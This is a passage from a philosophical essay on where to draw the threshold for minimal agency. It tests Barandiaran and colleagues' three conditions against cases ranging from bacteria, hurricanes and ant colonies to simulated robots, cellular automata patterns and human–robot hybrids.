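Barandiaran and colleagues call the definition "generative" because it describes an organisation that would produce the three conditions, rather than merely restating them. The network in clause 1 distinguishes itself from its surroundings by sustaining itself, which gives it individuality. It can also run down, so some changes help it and others threaten it, which gives it norms. Clause 2 adds that the system changes its own coupling with its surroundings, which is interactional asymmetry. This change helps the system continue, which connects its behaviour to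 its norms.

They also suggest that asymmetry grows out of self-maintenance. A living system constantly needs matter and energy from outside, so eventually it has to seek them out and avoid what could destroy it. This is true of most organisms, but it does not follow from clause 1. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, mention bacteria that live inside other organisms, in surroundings so stable and well supplied that the bacteria need not move. The definition therefore shows that one organisation *can* meet all three conditions, but not that self-maintenance alone leads to the other two.

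Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency when conditions require the living system to regulate its interactions. A bacterium whose host supplied everything might be alive without being an agent, unless regulation at its membrane is enough. They do not think life is necessary for agency, because clause 1 is not limited to chemistry. The clause also allows several networks to overlap in the same material.

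Their argument that the three conditions are jointly sufficient is that they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent. Levin could agree, since he disputes only that the conditions are necessary.

### Five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases, with these results:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the norm come from the system? | Is it an agent? |
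|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the exchange benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tremor is meant to isolate normativity. The person's body produces the movement, but not in response to any of the person's norms. The cell and the kitten are meant to isolate interactional asymmetry. Both benefit from what happens, but diffusion causes it in the cell's case and the mother cat causes it in the kitten's. A patient on an operating table is like the kitten in this respect. No case isolates individuality, because without an individual nothing can be a source of activity or have norms. The gas therefore fails all three conditions.

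The conditions overlap more in these cases than the table suggests. As Barandiaran and colleagues first state the normativity condition, a system must *regulate* its interaction by its own norms. The kitten does not regulate the warming, so it fails this condition too. It passes only under a weaker test, which requires just that the warming satisfy one of the kitten's norms. The tremor also arguably fails two conditions. When Barandiaran and colleagues introduce asymmetry, they say that an agent must not be driven by an isolated internal mechanism, and a tremor is roughly a case of that. The verdicts in the last column still hold, but asymmetry and normativity are closely connected.

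In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) doubts whether we can always distinguish a movement that misses its aim from one that is simply dysfunctional. Someone with a tremor who reaches for a glass of water and knocks it over seems to have made both kinds of movement. Barandiaran and Egbert's later test helps a little, because the reach, unlike the shaking, brings the water closer.

Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, raises a different objection to the kitten example, arguing that agency is connected to how an observer frames the situation. According to Tomczyk, Cummins replies that an observer who treats the whole family of cats as one system will find the source of the movement inside it, and the family will then meet all three conditions.

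An observer may ask about the family instead of the kitten, but that does not settle whether the family is an individual. The kittens depend on their mother, but she would survive without them, as a tree would survive without its mistletoe. If every process in an individual must depend on every other, the family is not an individual.

### Where other theorists draw the line

Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno count a chemical system as an agent if it maintains itself by controlling its own boundary conditions. Pumping ions is enough, and the system does not have to move or sense anything at a distance. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept such a system as an agent, but they do not restrict agency to metabolic systems, so a self-sustaining network of habits could qualify under their definition but not under Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's.

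Kauffman's threshold is stricter, because a protocell that maintained itself but could not reproduce would fail it. In 2006 Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken proposed that cognition begins with sensorimotor coordination, in which a system's movements change what it senses and what it senses guides its movements. If used as a threshold for agency, their criterion would exclude a protocell that only pumps ions and include a bacterium that swims. It would also include a wheeled robot, unless the coordination has to serve the system's own maintenance.

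Tyler Burge identifies primitive agency with behaviour by a whole organism rather than by one of its parts. A dog's running counts as agency, for example, but digestion by its stomach does not. His account matches ordinary judgements well and needs no theory of self-maintenance, but it assumes that we already know what an organism is, which is much of what the individuality condition is supposed to explain.

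According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), Denis Walsh defines agents as goal-directed systems with an adaptive repertoire, meaning a range of things they can do, which lets them experience their conditions as opportunities for reaching their goals or as obstacles to them. These opportunities are called "affordances". Among bacteria, for example, a sugar gradient affords food only to those that can swim. Whether a robot qualifies as an agent depends on what "experience" requires and on whether its goals have to be its own.

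Two recent proposals set the threshold higher. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil take people and higher animals as their model, and require that what a system does depend on what it has experienced and learned as an individual. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover does not qualify, although it does remarkable things by itself, because people prescribe what it does. They also exclude single-celled organisms, whose reactions to light, for instance, seem to depend on their kind and not on their individual history. But a bacterium can register that sugar is increasing only if it retains some trace of the earlier concentration, so its behavior depends at least partly on its own past. One could reply that a few seconds of memory is not learning, but it is then unclear how much history is enough.

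*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently as the essential property of agency. A bacterium presumably lacks this ability, while a robot that simulates several routes before choosing one has it. Barandiaran and colleagues would give the opposite verdict in both cases. The proposal identifies something important about planning, but it leaves aside whose interests the plan serves. It also defines agency in terms of an agent's "actions", a word that Barandiaran and colleagues think needs defining first.

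The next table applies seven of these thresholds to six cases. "Own" marks a verdict the theorists themselves give. All other entries are inferences from the theorists' criteria, and the theorists might dispute these inferences. The robot is an ordinary wheeled robot.

| Account | Thermostat | Hurricane | Virus | Protocell | Bacterium | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if it regulates its coupling (own) | Yes (own) | No (own) |
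| Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno | No | No | No | Yes, if it controls its boundary conditions (own) | Yes | No |
| Kauffman | No | No | No | Only if it reproduces and performs a work cycle | Yes (own) | No |
| Burge | No | No | Probably not | Only if it is an organism | Yes | No |
| Walsh | Unclear | No | Unclear | Only if it has a repertoire | Yes | Unclear |
| Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken | Probably not | No | No | Only if it senses and moves | Yes | Possibly |
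| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | No | No | No | No | No (own) | No (own) |

Most of these accounts agree about the bacterium, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the theorists modeled their definitions on it. The protocell reveals more of the differences between the accounts, since it would have to do something different to count as an agent under each one.

The virus is the hardest case for the 2009 definition. Outside a host, a virus particle is inert and has no processes to sustain. Inside a cell, the virus's genes direct the production of proteins, and in many viruses some of these proteins help copy the genes. The two processes enable each other, and they use the cell's machinery much as mistletoe uses a tree. An active infection might therefore satisfy clause 1.

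Some viruses that infect bacteria also seem to regulate their situation. They lie dormant in the host's DNA and start making new particles when that DNA is damaged, so they leave a host that may be about to die. But the new particles escape by bursting the cell, which ends the network of processes inside it. Only the virus's lineage survives, so clause 2 probably excludes the virus. Anyone who thinks reproduction can be a norm in its own right, as the salmon's last journey suggests, has less reason to exclude it.

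### Hurricanes and ecosystems

A hurricane comes close to satisfying the 2009 definition. Warm seawater evaporates into the air that spirals inwards. As the air rises, its moisture condenses and releases heat. The heat keeps the air rising, which draws in more moist air from below. Each process depends on the others, and the storm decays when it moves over land and loses its supply of warm water.

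Tomczyk asks what distinguishes a hurricane from a bacterium and cites the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee's answer that action requires the ability to select between alternatives. This criterion is hard to apply because a bacterium's tumbling follows physical laws, as a storm's path does. Tomczyk recognises that it presupposes a kind of causation that goes beyond such laws.

A hurricane partly moves itself, which complicates the simpler answer clause 2 seems to offer, that a hurricane does not regulate its coupling with the sea. Its circulation interacts with the Earth's rotation and makes it drift slowly towards the pole. The storm therefore modulates its coupling, but the drift usually takes it towards colder water, which weakens it.

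Suppose a hurricane happens to drift over unusually warm water and grows stronger. Its own circulation has changed its coupling, and the change has helped to maintain it. Taken literally, clause 2 is satisfied, and the hurricane is an agent for as long as chance keeps it over warm water. The clause is too loose here, and it was too strict when it excluded a bacterium that swims towards false sugar. Both problems arise because the clause depends on the result of a change and not on what the change responds to.

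Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity avoids this overattribution because the storm was not responding to its own decline. It would have drifted the same way even if the warm water had been on its other side. Barandiaran and colleagues probably intend something similar, since the short version of their definition requires an agent to regulate its coupling "according to the norms" that its viability conditions establish.

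Ecosystems pose the same problem on a larger scale. In a rainforest, plants, animals and decomposers depend on one another, and the trees release water vapour that later falls as rain on other trees. So the forest helps to maintain the conditions it needs. But in a drought, trees tend to protect themselves by closing the pores in their leaves and releasing less water, which can reduce the rainfall on which the forest depends. Each tree is regulating itself, without anything regulating the forest as a whole.

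It is also hard to specify what would count as failure for an ecosystem. When a lake slowly fills with silt and becomes a meadow, one could say that the ecosystem has died or that it has become a different one. A bacterium that bursts has clearly died. An ecosystem with clearer boundaries and some regulation of the whole could still qualify as an agent, so the definition does not exclude ecosystems in principle.

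### Flocks, colonies and companies

Stapleton and Froese use the three conditions to test groups whose members are already agents. A simulated flock needs only three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays near the centre of the group. They think such a flock may be an individual and probably moves itself more than its surroundings move it. But they argue that it fails the normativity condition, because it exists if its members follow the rules and otherwise does not. With no degrees of survival in between, it has nothing to regulate.

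That reasoning seems too hasty, because a real flock can become ragged and then close up again. A better reason for the same conclusion is that each bird closes up for its own safety, so the norm belongs to the individual birds.

Ant colonies are more convincing examples of collective agents. Food supply, nest temperature and threat level are properties of the colony, and they change what individual ants do in ways that keep the colony viable. Some ants guard the entrance, chemical markers distinguish members from strangers, and ants die defending the nest. This behaviour is hard to explain as individual ants maintaining themselves. Stapleton and Froese conclude that such colonies may be the clearest examples of collective agents, although a colony can move to a new nest only if each ant walks.

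Stapleton and Froese are less sure that the cells of an animal's body are agents, because the body constrains these cells so tightly that it might seem to have taken over their agency. It can even cause some of them to destroy themselves. Stapleton and Froese suggest, however, that on the scale at which a cell interacts with things, the body is just a restrictive environment in which the cell may still be an agent.

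Companies are a harder case because people design them. Tomczyk discusses an objection by the systems theorist John Mingers, who argues that a group does not produce its members. People come from elsewhere, can leave when they like and can belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this objection by treating a social system as made of communications that produce further communications. Mingers replied that Luhmann had not explained how communications arise from the people who communicate.

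Mingers's first objection is a good reason not to call a company autopoietic, but the 2009 definition requires only that the company's *processes* sustain one another. Sales pay for wages, wages keep people working, and their work produces what the company sells. People can come and go while this continues, just as molecules pass through a cell. When money runs short, a company can also respond to its decline by cutting costs or finding a new product.

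It remains doubtful whether a company has norms of its own. Tomczyk argues that a group's norms arise from the process by which it forms itself and, following the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass, uses a queue as an example. The example does not support her argument well, because people who join a queue already know the rule from elsewhere, and a queue does nothing to keep itself going. Tomczyk herself finds it hard to say what goal a queue has.

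An organisation that outlives its purpose is better evidence. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after vaccines had brought the disease under control. Its founders' goal cannot explain why it continued, although the wishes of its staff and supporters might. Some companies therefore have a reasonable claim to be agents on this definition, but separating the norms of the whole from those of its members is much harder for a company than for an ant colony.

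### People and their devices

Tomczyk also argues that a person using a smartphone or computer can form a single agent with it. She builds on the "extended mind" thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a device can be part of someone's cognitive system. In her version, the person and the device must continuously affect each other while they work on a task. She concludes that such a system meets all three conditions, although it is not alive as a whole, because it sets its own boundaries, acts from within itself and pursues something of value to it.

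She concedes that the human part is responsible for meeting each condition. This seems to undermine her conclusion, since by the same reasoning a cyclist and a bicycle would together be an additional agent. The phone does not run down faster when its owner puts it away, and the owner can live without it. The phone and its owner work together closely, but they do not form a network of mutually dependent processes, so it is simpler to say that one agent is using a tool.

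Some tools may be exceptions. A blind person who uses a device that turns camera images into sounds may develop perceptual habits that persist only through regular use and involve the device at every step. If such habits can form an autonomous network, the device might be part of it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of tools open.

If the threshold is too strict in excluding teams, the error is fairly small, because a team's members can still count as agents. Underattribution is more serious when it leaves no agent at all. Stapleton and Froese warn that we intuitively make this mistake with plants, which seem passive until a speeded-up film shows them climbing and strangling their neighbours. They also mention a lizard that plays dead until a cat loses interest. The definition can accommodate plants because it sets no speed at which an agent must act, and the motionless lizard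 because asymmetry requires only that a system be able to modulate its coupling at certain times.

### Agency as something that happens in situations

All these tests are meant to determine whether a given *system* is an agent. In *Situated Agency*, McGann argues that agency happens in situations, not in individuals. He accepts the three conditions as a starting point. Since asymmetry consists in modulating the coupling between a system and its environment, he infers that agency arises between the two.

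McGann thinks norms lie partly outside the agent too. A tailor cuts cloth well or badly by standards that depend on the fabric, the customs of the trade and current fashions, none of which is wholly inside the tailor. McGann also draws on the psychologist Roger Barker, who observed children in a small American town throughout their days. Barker found he could predict some aspects of their behaviour better from their setting, such as a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game, than from the individual child's tendencies.

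The argument from coupling shows less than McGann claims. Sugar dissolves only in a suitable liquid, but solubility is still a property of the sugar. Similarly, a bacterium can act only in an environment, but it may still be the bacterium that acts. McGann himself says that a situation can involve agency only if it contains agents. And because the 2009 definition is relative to a coupling, it already implies that agency is not a fixed property a system has in every interaction.

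His argument about norms is more troubling. If the tailor's standards can come from the surrounding culture, it is less clear why a thermostat's standard should be ruled out for coming from the household. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply, as they do for social norms in general, that success or failure affects the person. A tailor who keeps cutting badly loses customers and perhaps an identity as a tailor, whereas a thermostat has nothing comparable to lose. On this reply, a norm can come from anywhere, as long as the system has something at stake in meeting it.

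## Simulated and chemical systems that test the criteria

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde treat a bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming as the clear case of an agent. Whether metabolism has this influence in real bacteria is an empirical question, and for decades most biologists thought that it did not in *E. coli*, the best-studied species.

### What attracts a bacterium

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported experiments on chemotaxis, the movement of cells towards or away from chemicals. *E. coli* swam towards some chemicals that it could not metabolise and ignored others that it metabolised extensively. Some mutants no longer swam towards a chemical but could still metabolise it. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical was neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction to it. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010)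 recounts that most later research assumed that metabolism builds a bacterium's sensors and motors but does not affect how they work from moment to moment.

Swimming towards a useless chemical is compatible with the 2009 definition, provided that agents can make mistakes. A sensory system unaffected by metabolism is a problem for the definition, because it looks like the kind of central controller that Barandiaran and colleagues' footnote excludes. If it is one, *E. coli* would not be an agent when it swims up a gradient.

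Some other bacteria fit the definition better. *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. If experimenters block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming towards that attractant but still swims towards others. When it has another food, it stops swimming towards any of the attractants researchers have tested.

The evidence on whether chemotaxis in *E. coli* depends on metabolism is mixed. Adler found that glycerol, which the bacterium metabolises, did not attract it, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues later observed attraction at similar concentrations. *E. coli* must also process oxygen chemically to be attracted to it, and it still shows a limited form of chemotaxis when researchers remove most of the usual signalling machinery. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, takes such findings to suggest that *E. coli* uses both metabolism-dependent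 and metabolism-independent mechanisms.

The paradigm case therefore seems to exist, but not every swimming bacterium is an example of it. The 2009 definition makes agency relative to a coupling, so *E. coli* might be an agent when it swims towards oxygen but not when it swims towards a chemical that only its receptors respond to. This is consistent, though it is odd for agency to differ between two swims that use the same motors.

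### A simulated bacterium without sensors

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo asked how much of this behaviour a metabolism could produce without any sensors. Each of their simulated bacteria contains a catalyst that turns outside material and energy into more of itself and steadily degrades. The more catalyst a bacterium has, the more likely it is to tumble. A poorly fed bacterium therefore runs in long straight lines and wanders widely, while a well-fed one tumbles so often that it stays in place. This strategy of stopping in good places is simpler than the gradient-climbing usually found in *E. coli*, and some real bacteria use it.

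Egbert and colleagues spread 100 simulated bacteria evenly over a square with a food source, and the bacteria gathered around the food. Adding a second food everywhere stopped them from gathering, because they were already well fed. In an arena with two foods in different corners, a chemical that blocked the use of one food made the bacteria leave that corner but had no effect in the other corner. A poison repelled the bacteria although they had no sensor for it. These results match what biologists had observed in real bacteria.

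In one further experiment, bacteria were attracted to a chemical only if they had already picked up a second chemical needed to use it. In another, the concentrations of two nutrients increased in different directions, and a toxin covered part of the square. Over 50 trials, 5,000 bacteria gathered where the mixture as a whole best supported their metabolism, rather than where either nutrient was most concentrated. Such a bacterium could respond appropriately to a substance that neither it nor its ancestors had encountered.

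This only partly answers the threat. Egbert and colleagues describe the model as a proof of concept, and it leaves out, among other things, the energy needed for movement. They also mention that the catalyst need not produce more of itself, since a simpler reaction would have given much of the same behaviour. A threshold theorist can accept this, because the definition concerns organisation, not behaviour. But the catalyst's self-production, which makes the simulated bacterium a candidate for agency, then does little to explain how it moves.

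The model also does not test individuality, because a simulated bacterium consists of a position, a direction and a list of concentrations, and the modellers decide what is inside it. The bacterium's movement depends on its own condition and changes what it encounters, so it satisfies interactional asymmetry. The model comes closer to normativity than Barandiaran and Egbert's later protocell, which sensed only food, but the model's link between catalyst and tumbling is fixed.

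Responding only to its metabolism is not always the best way for a cell to survive. In Egbert's 2013 model, a cell dies if its metabolites run out and bursts if they become too concentrated. He compared a cell that always sought the same food level with two that responded only to their metabolism, one to the amount of metabolites and the other to how fast that amount was changing. Each died in some situations that it could have survived by behaving differently. A cell that could switch between seeking a food level and responding to metabolic change survived in more situations than any of the other three.

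In the model cell from earlier sections, each simple strategy can fail. If the cell always sought a supply of 2.1, it would die when its store was at 0.6, because it would then need a supply of about 2.27 to recover. If it responded only to its store, it would ignore a poor supply until the store had fallen. A receptor that works independently of metabolism can therefore help a cell meet its own norms, as long as metabolism also has some influence on what the cell does. This favours the weaker reading of the 2009 footnote, which allows specialised regulators that the rest of the system can adjust.

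### Habits that persist by being exercised

Metabolism may not be the only basis for agency. Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran argued in their 2017 book *Sensorimotor Life* that a network of activities can sustain itself much as a network of chemical reactions does. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) defines this sensorimotor autonomy as an agent's capacity to sustain and regulate the structures that generate its behaviour.

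Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, illustrate the parts of such a network with someone bouncing a basketball. The player pushes the ball down, prepares for its return and receives it, and each step creates the conditions for the next. Activities like this can support, require or inhibit one another. If they form a network that would fall apart without being exercised, some actions are good or bad for that network. An action that is good for the network can still be bad for the body, as when a smoking habit sustains itself while damaging the lungs. On the 2017 account, a single habit is only a first approximation to an agent, which needs a whole network.

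Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a robot controller to show how a habit might maintain itself. They compare it to a path across grass. Walkers wear the grass down, and the worn grass attracts more walkers. The controller works as follows:

1. It treats the robot's present state as a point *x*, whose coordinates are all the sensor readings and motor settings. For a robot with one light sensor and one motor, *x* is a point on a plane.
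2. As the robot moves, the controller adds "nodes". Each node records a past state *p*, the velocity *v* at which that state was changing, and a weight *w*.
3. When the robot returns to a similar state, nearby nodes drive the motors to repeat the recorded change and to steer back towards the old path. Heavier nodes have more influence.
4. A node's weight fades with time and grows when the robot passes close to it.

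The steering in step 3 uses the difference between the node's state and the robot's, *a* = *p* − *x*, but only the part of it at right angles to the recorded motion. Egbert and Barandiaran (2015), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the formula for this, which amounts to

Γ(a, v) = a − (a · v/‖v‖) v/‖v‖

If the recorded motion was eastward and the node lies 3 units east and 2 units north of the robot's state, the formula keeps only the 2 units north. The node therefore draws the robot back onto the path without changing its speed along the path.

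Such a habit is precarious because the nodes that keep the robot on its circuit last only if the robot passes them often enough. In a simplified example, each node loses 1 unit of weight per second and gains 5 whenever the robot passes. If the circuit takes 4 seconds, each node has a net gain of 1 unit per lap and the habit persists. If an obstacle lengthens the circuit to 6 seconds, each node has a net loss of 1 unit per lap and the habit eventually disappears.

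In simulations, Egbert and Barandiaran found that self-maintaining patterns could form spontaneously. A 2022 robotics study found that robots with vision formed habits that were more like one another than like the habits of robots with hearing. This suggests that a habit depends on the robot's body and surroundings as well as its memory.

Egbert (2018) applied the 2009 definition to this model in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*. He argues that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals and adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them stay viable. The candidate for agency is the structure of activity, which can disappear while the robot's body stays intact. This structure is a plausible case of individuality, and it also has a claim to interactional asymmetry because it changes what the robot senses by driving its motors.

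Normativity is harder to establish, because a change can benefit a system without being a response to danger, as when a hurricane drifts over warm water. Egbert usefully compares the habits' adaptation with the two forms of bacterial chemotaxis. In the basic controller, a fading node has less influence on the motors, so a weakening habit becomes less able to bring the robot back. None of the four steps detects and counteracts this fading, so any regulation would have to come from how the whole structure changes.

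Woolford and Egbert's controller comes closer. It monitors whether each new performance supports an established network of activities, and strengthens or weakens its records accordingly. With this controller, a simulated robot learned to discriminate between objects without an external score for success. But Woolford and Egbert gave the controller the network it had to maintain, so they still supplied part of the standard.

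### Gliders

Researchers can use a cellular automaton to see whether anything like an individual forms in a system that starts without a body, sensors or motors. The best-known one is the Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is either live or dead. A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live square stays live if two or three are. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. It travels because squares become live on one side of it and die on the other, not because any square moves.

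Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, studied the glider because its surroundings can affect it in only a limited number of ways at each step. He could therefore go through all of these disturbances and identify which ones destroy it. The glider's reactions to the disturbances it survives make up its "cognitive domain", a term from Maturana and Varela. Such research has generally found gliders fragile, and a collision with another pattern often destroys them.

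Beer's analysis gives a glider's viability conditions more exactly than anyone could for a bacterium, but it doesn't show that the glider regulates anything. A glider that survives a disturbance has followed the same rule as one that doesn't, and it hasn't changed its behaviour in response to danger. The glider's boundary also depends partly on the analyst, who has to decide how many of the surrounding dead squares to include, because an extra live square there could destroy the glider.

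### Patterns that survive obstacles

In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025), Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues looked for sturdier patterns in Lenia, a version of the Game of Life in which squares take any value between 0 and 1. They added obstacles that destroy whatever enters them. They then searched for rules, controlled by 132 numbers, and starting patterns that would produce something able to move among the obstacles without falling apart. Their program generated targets further and further across the grid and adjusted the numbers in small steps to bring the pattern closer to each one.

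A pattern counted as a "sensorimotor agent" if it held together, moved, and survived in at least 95% of obstacle layouts. Ten runs of the guided search produced 1,600 sets of rules and starting patterns. Of these, 486 gave stable moving patterns, and 261 of those passed the obstacle test. A random search through 117,000 sets gave only 30 stable moving patterns, of which 20 passed. The guided search was much better at finding moving patterns, but a larger share of the few found by random search passed the test, so surviving obstacles may require little beyond holding a moving shape.

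The best patterns survived almost every time in grids with up to 48 obstacles, though fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. Several kept their shapes separate when they met other patterns governed by the same rules. A pattern in an empty grid rebuilt itself and changed direction after Hamon and colleagues cut a piece out of it.

There is a good case for counting these patterns as individuals, because local interactions produce and restore their shape. They also change course, which affects what they meet next. It is harder to tell whether their robustness amounts to a norm. A robustness score can't settle this, because it only measures how often a pattern survives, and a marble in a bowl would also score well if survival meant returning to the bottom.

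One point in the patterns' favour is that they have no separate sensors and detect an obstacle only through the damage it does to them, so their behaviour depends on the state of the thing that needs preserving, as in metabolism-based chemotaxis. But the pattern in the empty grid turned when there was nothing to avoid, so the turn may be a by-product of regrowth that happens to be useful near obstacles.

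An experimenter could test this by damaging patterns to different degrees before they met the same obstacle. If those closer to disintegration turned more sharply towards safety, they would be following something like Barandiaran and Egbert's normative field. Hamon and colleagues do not report such a test. Their patterns also cannot starve, because they need no food and matter in this version of Lenia can appear and vanish. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding a need for food and conservation of matter in future work.

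### Droplets that swim

In 2007 Martin Hanczyc and colleagues described an oil droplet that moves by itself in alkaline water. The droplet contains a compound that reacts with the water to make a soap-like substance. When this substance forms unevenly over the surface, differences in surface tension make the oil circulate, which pushes the droplet along. The circulation also brings more of the compound to the surface, so the reaction and the movement sustain each other. In a chemical gradient, the droplets moved in a consistent direction.

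A swimming droplet fails the normativity condition, though it can look very much like a bacterium. As in a candle flame, a single process continues while conditions allow. When the fuel runs out, the circulation stops but surface tension still holds the oil together as a droplet, so only the movement is precarious. The droplet cannot replace the fuel the experimenter supplied, and moving into more alkaline water would probably use up that fuel sooner.

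### Real and represented precariousness

The following verdicts are tentative, and they assume that processes inside a simulation count as real.

| System | Is it an individual? | Does it modulate its coupling? | Does it regulate this by its own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated metabolism-based bacterium | Partly, because the modellers supply its boundary | Yes | Partly |
| Habit in a simulated robot | Yes, as a pattern of activity | Probably | Doubtful |
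| Glider | Partly | No | No |
| Obstacle-surviving Lenia pattern | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Swimming oil droplet | Only its circulation | Weakly | No |

Many threshold theorists would reject the assumption that a simulated system can meet the criteria for agency. Froese and Di Paolo distinguish behavioural autonomy, which is roughly what engineers mean by autonomy, from constitutive autonomy, in which a system constitutes its own identity under precarious conditions. A simulation can clearly have behavioural autonomy. The dispute is over whether anything in a simulation can be precarious or whether the simulation only represents something precarious.

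Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated protocell seems only to represent decay. When the protocell dies, the value of *A* falls to zero, but the computer stores zero as easily as any other number, and nothing in the machine breaks down. The protocell decays because its equation contains the term −*A*. If a programmer deleted that term, even the smallest supply of food would sustain the protocell. No chemist can remove decay from a real cell so easily. The same doubt applies to language-model agents that stop when a budget runs out, since a budget is also a stored number that a program reduces.

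Gliders and habits are harder to dismiss because they do not represent something else. A glider is a pattern in the states of a machine, and it actually vanishes if the wrong square changes. Its fragility depends on rules the programmer chose, but a bacterium's fragility also depends on laws it did not produce. Someone can pause a glider and restart it later, just as laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them. If precariousness means only that processes stop unless their network keeps them going, then gliders and habits are precarious.

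To exclude simulated patterns such as the glider, a threshold theorist needs a reason why the decay must come from a system's materials and not from a programmed rule. The programmer's intentions would not be a good enough reason, because origins don't matter on the organisational account. A better reason is that a bacterium has to obtain energy and use it to replace its decaying parts. The computer does the corresponding work for a glider by storing the state of every square, and it would do much the same work if the grid were empty. On this view, the glider is a fragile pattern that does not maintain what it consists of.

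A physical robot with Egbert and Barandiaran's controller would be an intermediate case. Its habits would depend on real motors and surroundings, and a physical obstacle could end them. But software would still make its nodes fade by subtraction, and a programmer could remove that step without changing anything else about the robot. Whether that disqualifies the habits depends on whether agency requires a system to do the physical work of maintaining itself. The 2009 definition does not explicitly require this, and adding the requirement would make sensorimotor autonomy much less independent of metabolism than its defenders intend.

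## Whether the threshold is arbitrary

Gliders and robot habits are hard to classify because they seem to meet the conditions for agency only partly. Continuum theorists expect such cases wherever anyone draws a line. They argue that if intermediate cases always connect the two sides, only our choice determines where the line goes.

### The argument from small steps

Levin finds it implausible that animals without true cognition ever had offspring that suddenly had it, or that an embryo without preferences turns abruptly into an animal with them. Applied to agency and evolution, his reasoning becomes:

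1. Every agent alive today descends from things that, according to threshold theorists, were not agents.
2. Each generation differed only slightly from the one before.
3. A slight difference cannot turn a non-agent into an agent.
4. So no generation contained the first agent.
5. So there was some agency all along.

Threshold theorists can accept the claims about ancestry, but they should reject the claim that a slight difference never separates an agent from a non-agent. The paradox of the heap depends on the same kind of claim. If adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then no amount of sand is a heap. Likewise, if we start from a molecule that is not an agent, it follows that people are not agents either. Levin avoids this result by supposing that the earliest ancestors already had a little agency, but the smallness of the steps is no more reason to accept that than to conclude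 that people have no agency.

A gradual path can also lead to something new. Milk probably evolved from skin secretions that kept eggs moist, and no mother was clearly the first to produce it, but this doesn't imply that lizards produce milk to some small degree. Philosophers disagree about whether a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can find or no exact boundary, but on either view there can be things the word clearly applies to and things it clearly doesn't.

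Levin words his claim more carefully than the argument above. He says only that nobody has shown the transitions between levels of cognition to be all-or-nothing, or fast compared with an agent's lifetime. A change that took a million years would be consistent with this and would still be a transition. *TAMING of the abrupt emergence* (2026) uses Levin's framework to defend the continuity of mind, and favours a smooth account of the origin of consciousness over an abrupt one. Even if that is right about consciousness, something can arise smoothly without having been present from the start.

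"Continuity" can also mean several things. In *Life–Mind Continuity*, Oest separates the question of which things are both alive and minded from the question of how the properties that make something a mind relate to those that make something alive. One popular answer to the second question is that mental properties are an enriched version of properties found in all life. Oest points out that with enough enrichment, the same concepts might no longer apply to both. Similarly, a bacterium's regulation could be an enriched version of what keeps a candle burning, even if the candle is not an agent to any degree.

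### The argument from hybrids

Evolution has left gaps between existing organisms, and engineers could fill them. Levin imagines a series of hybrids that starts with a human brain connected to assistive devices, 95% human and 5% robotic, and ends with a robot that carries some cultured human brain cells, in the opposite proportions. He asks how many living cells a robot must contain before their cognition spreads to the whole. No number will do, he says, "because there is no such line", though he adds that at least nobody has proposed a convincing one. The argument is:

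1. Engineers can build a series of hybrids between any agent and any non-agent, with only slight differences between neighbours.
2. No percentage of living material marks the point where the hybrids become agents.
3. So agents and non-agents are not distinct kinds.

A threshold theorist can agree about the percentages, because the 2009 definition concerns how a system is organised, not what it is made of. Levin mentions experiments in which a dish of neurons learned to fly a simulated aircraft. The neurons were presumably fed even if the aircraft crashed. If they instead steered a robot that had to find their nutrients, the steering would help to keep the neurons alive, and the neurons would keep the steering going. Two hybrids could contain the same number of living cells and differ in this way.

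Engineers could introduce that difference gradually too, by letting the robot supply 1% of the nutrients, then 2%, and so on. This version of the argument no longer depends on the wrong variable, but it still assumes that a series of intermediates erases the distinction between its ends. It need not, since horses and donkeys are different species even though mules are intermediate between them.

A threshold drawn through an existing gap between known systems would be convenient for now, but a new hybrid might fall on the line. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, treats cognition as graded but finds that known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. Some of these regions may reflect physical constraints, but Solé and colleagues think that much of the empty space in their map of systems without nervous systems contains designs that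 neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced. They also position systems only relative to one another, so the width of a gap has no exact meaning.

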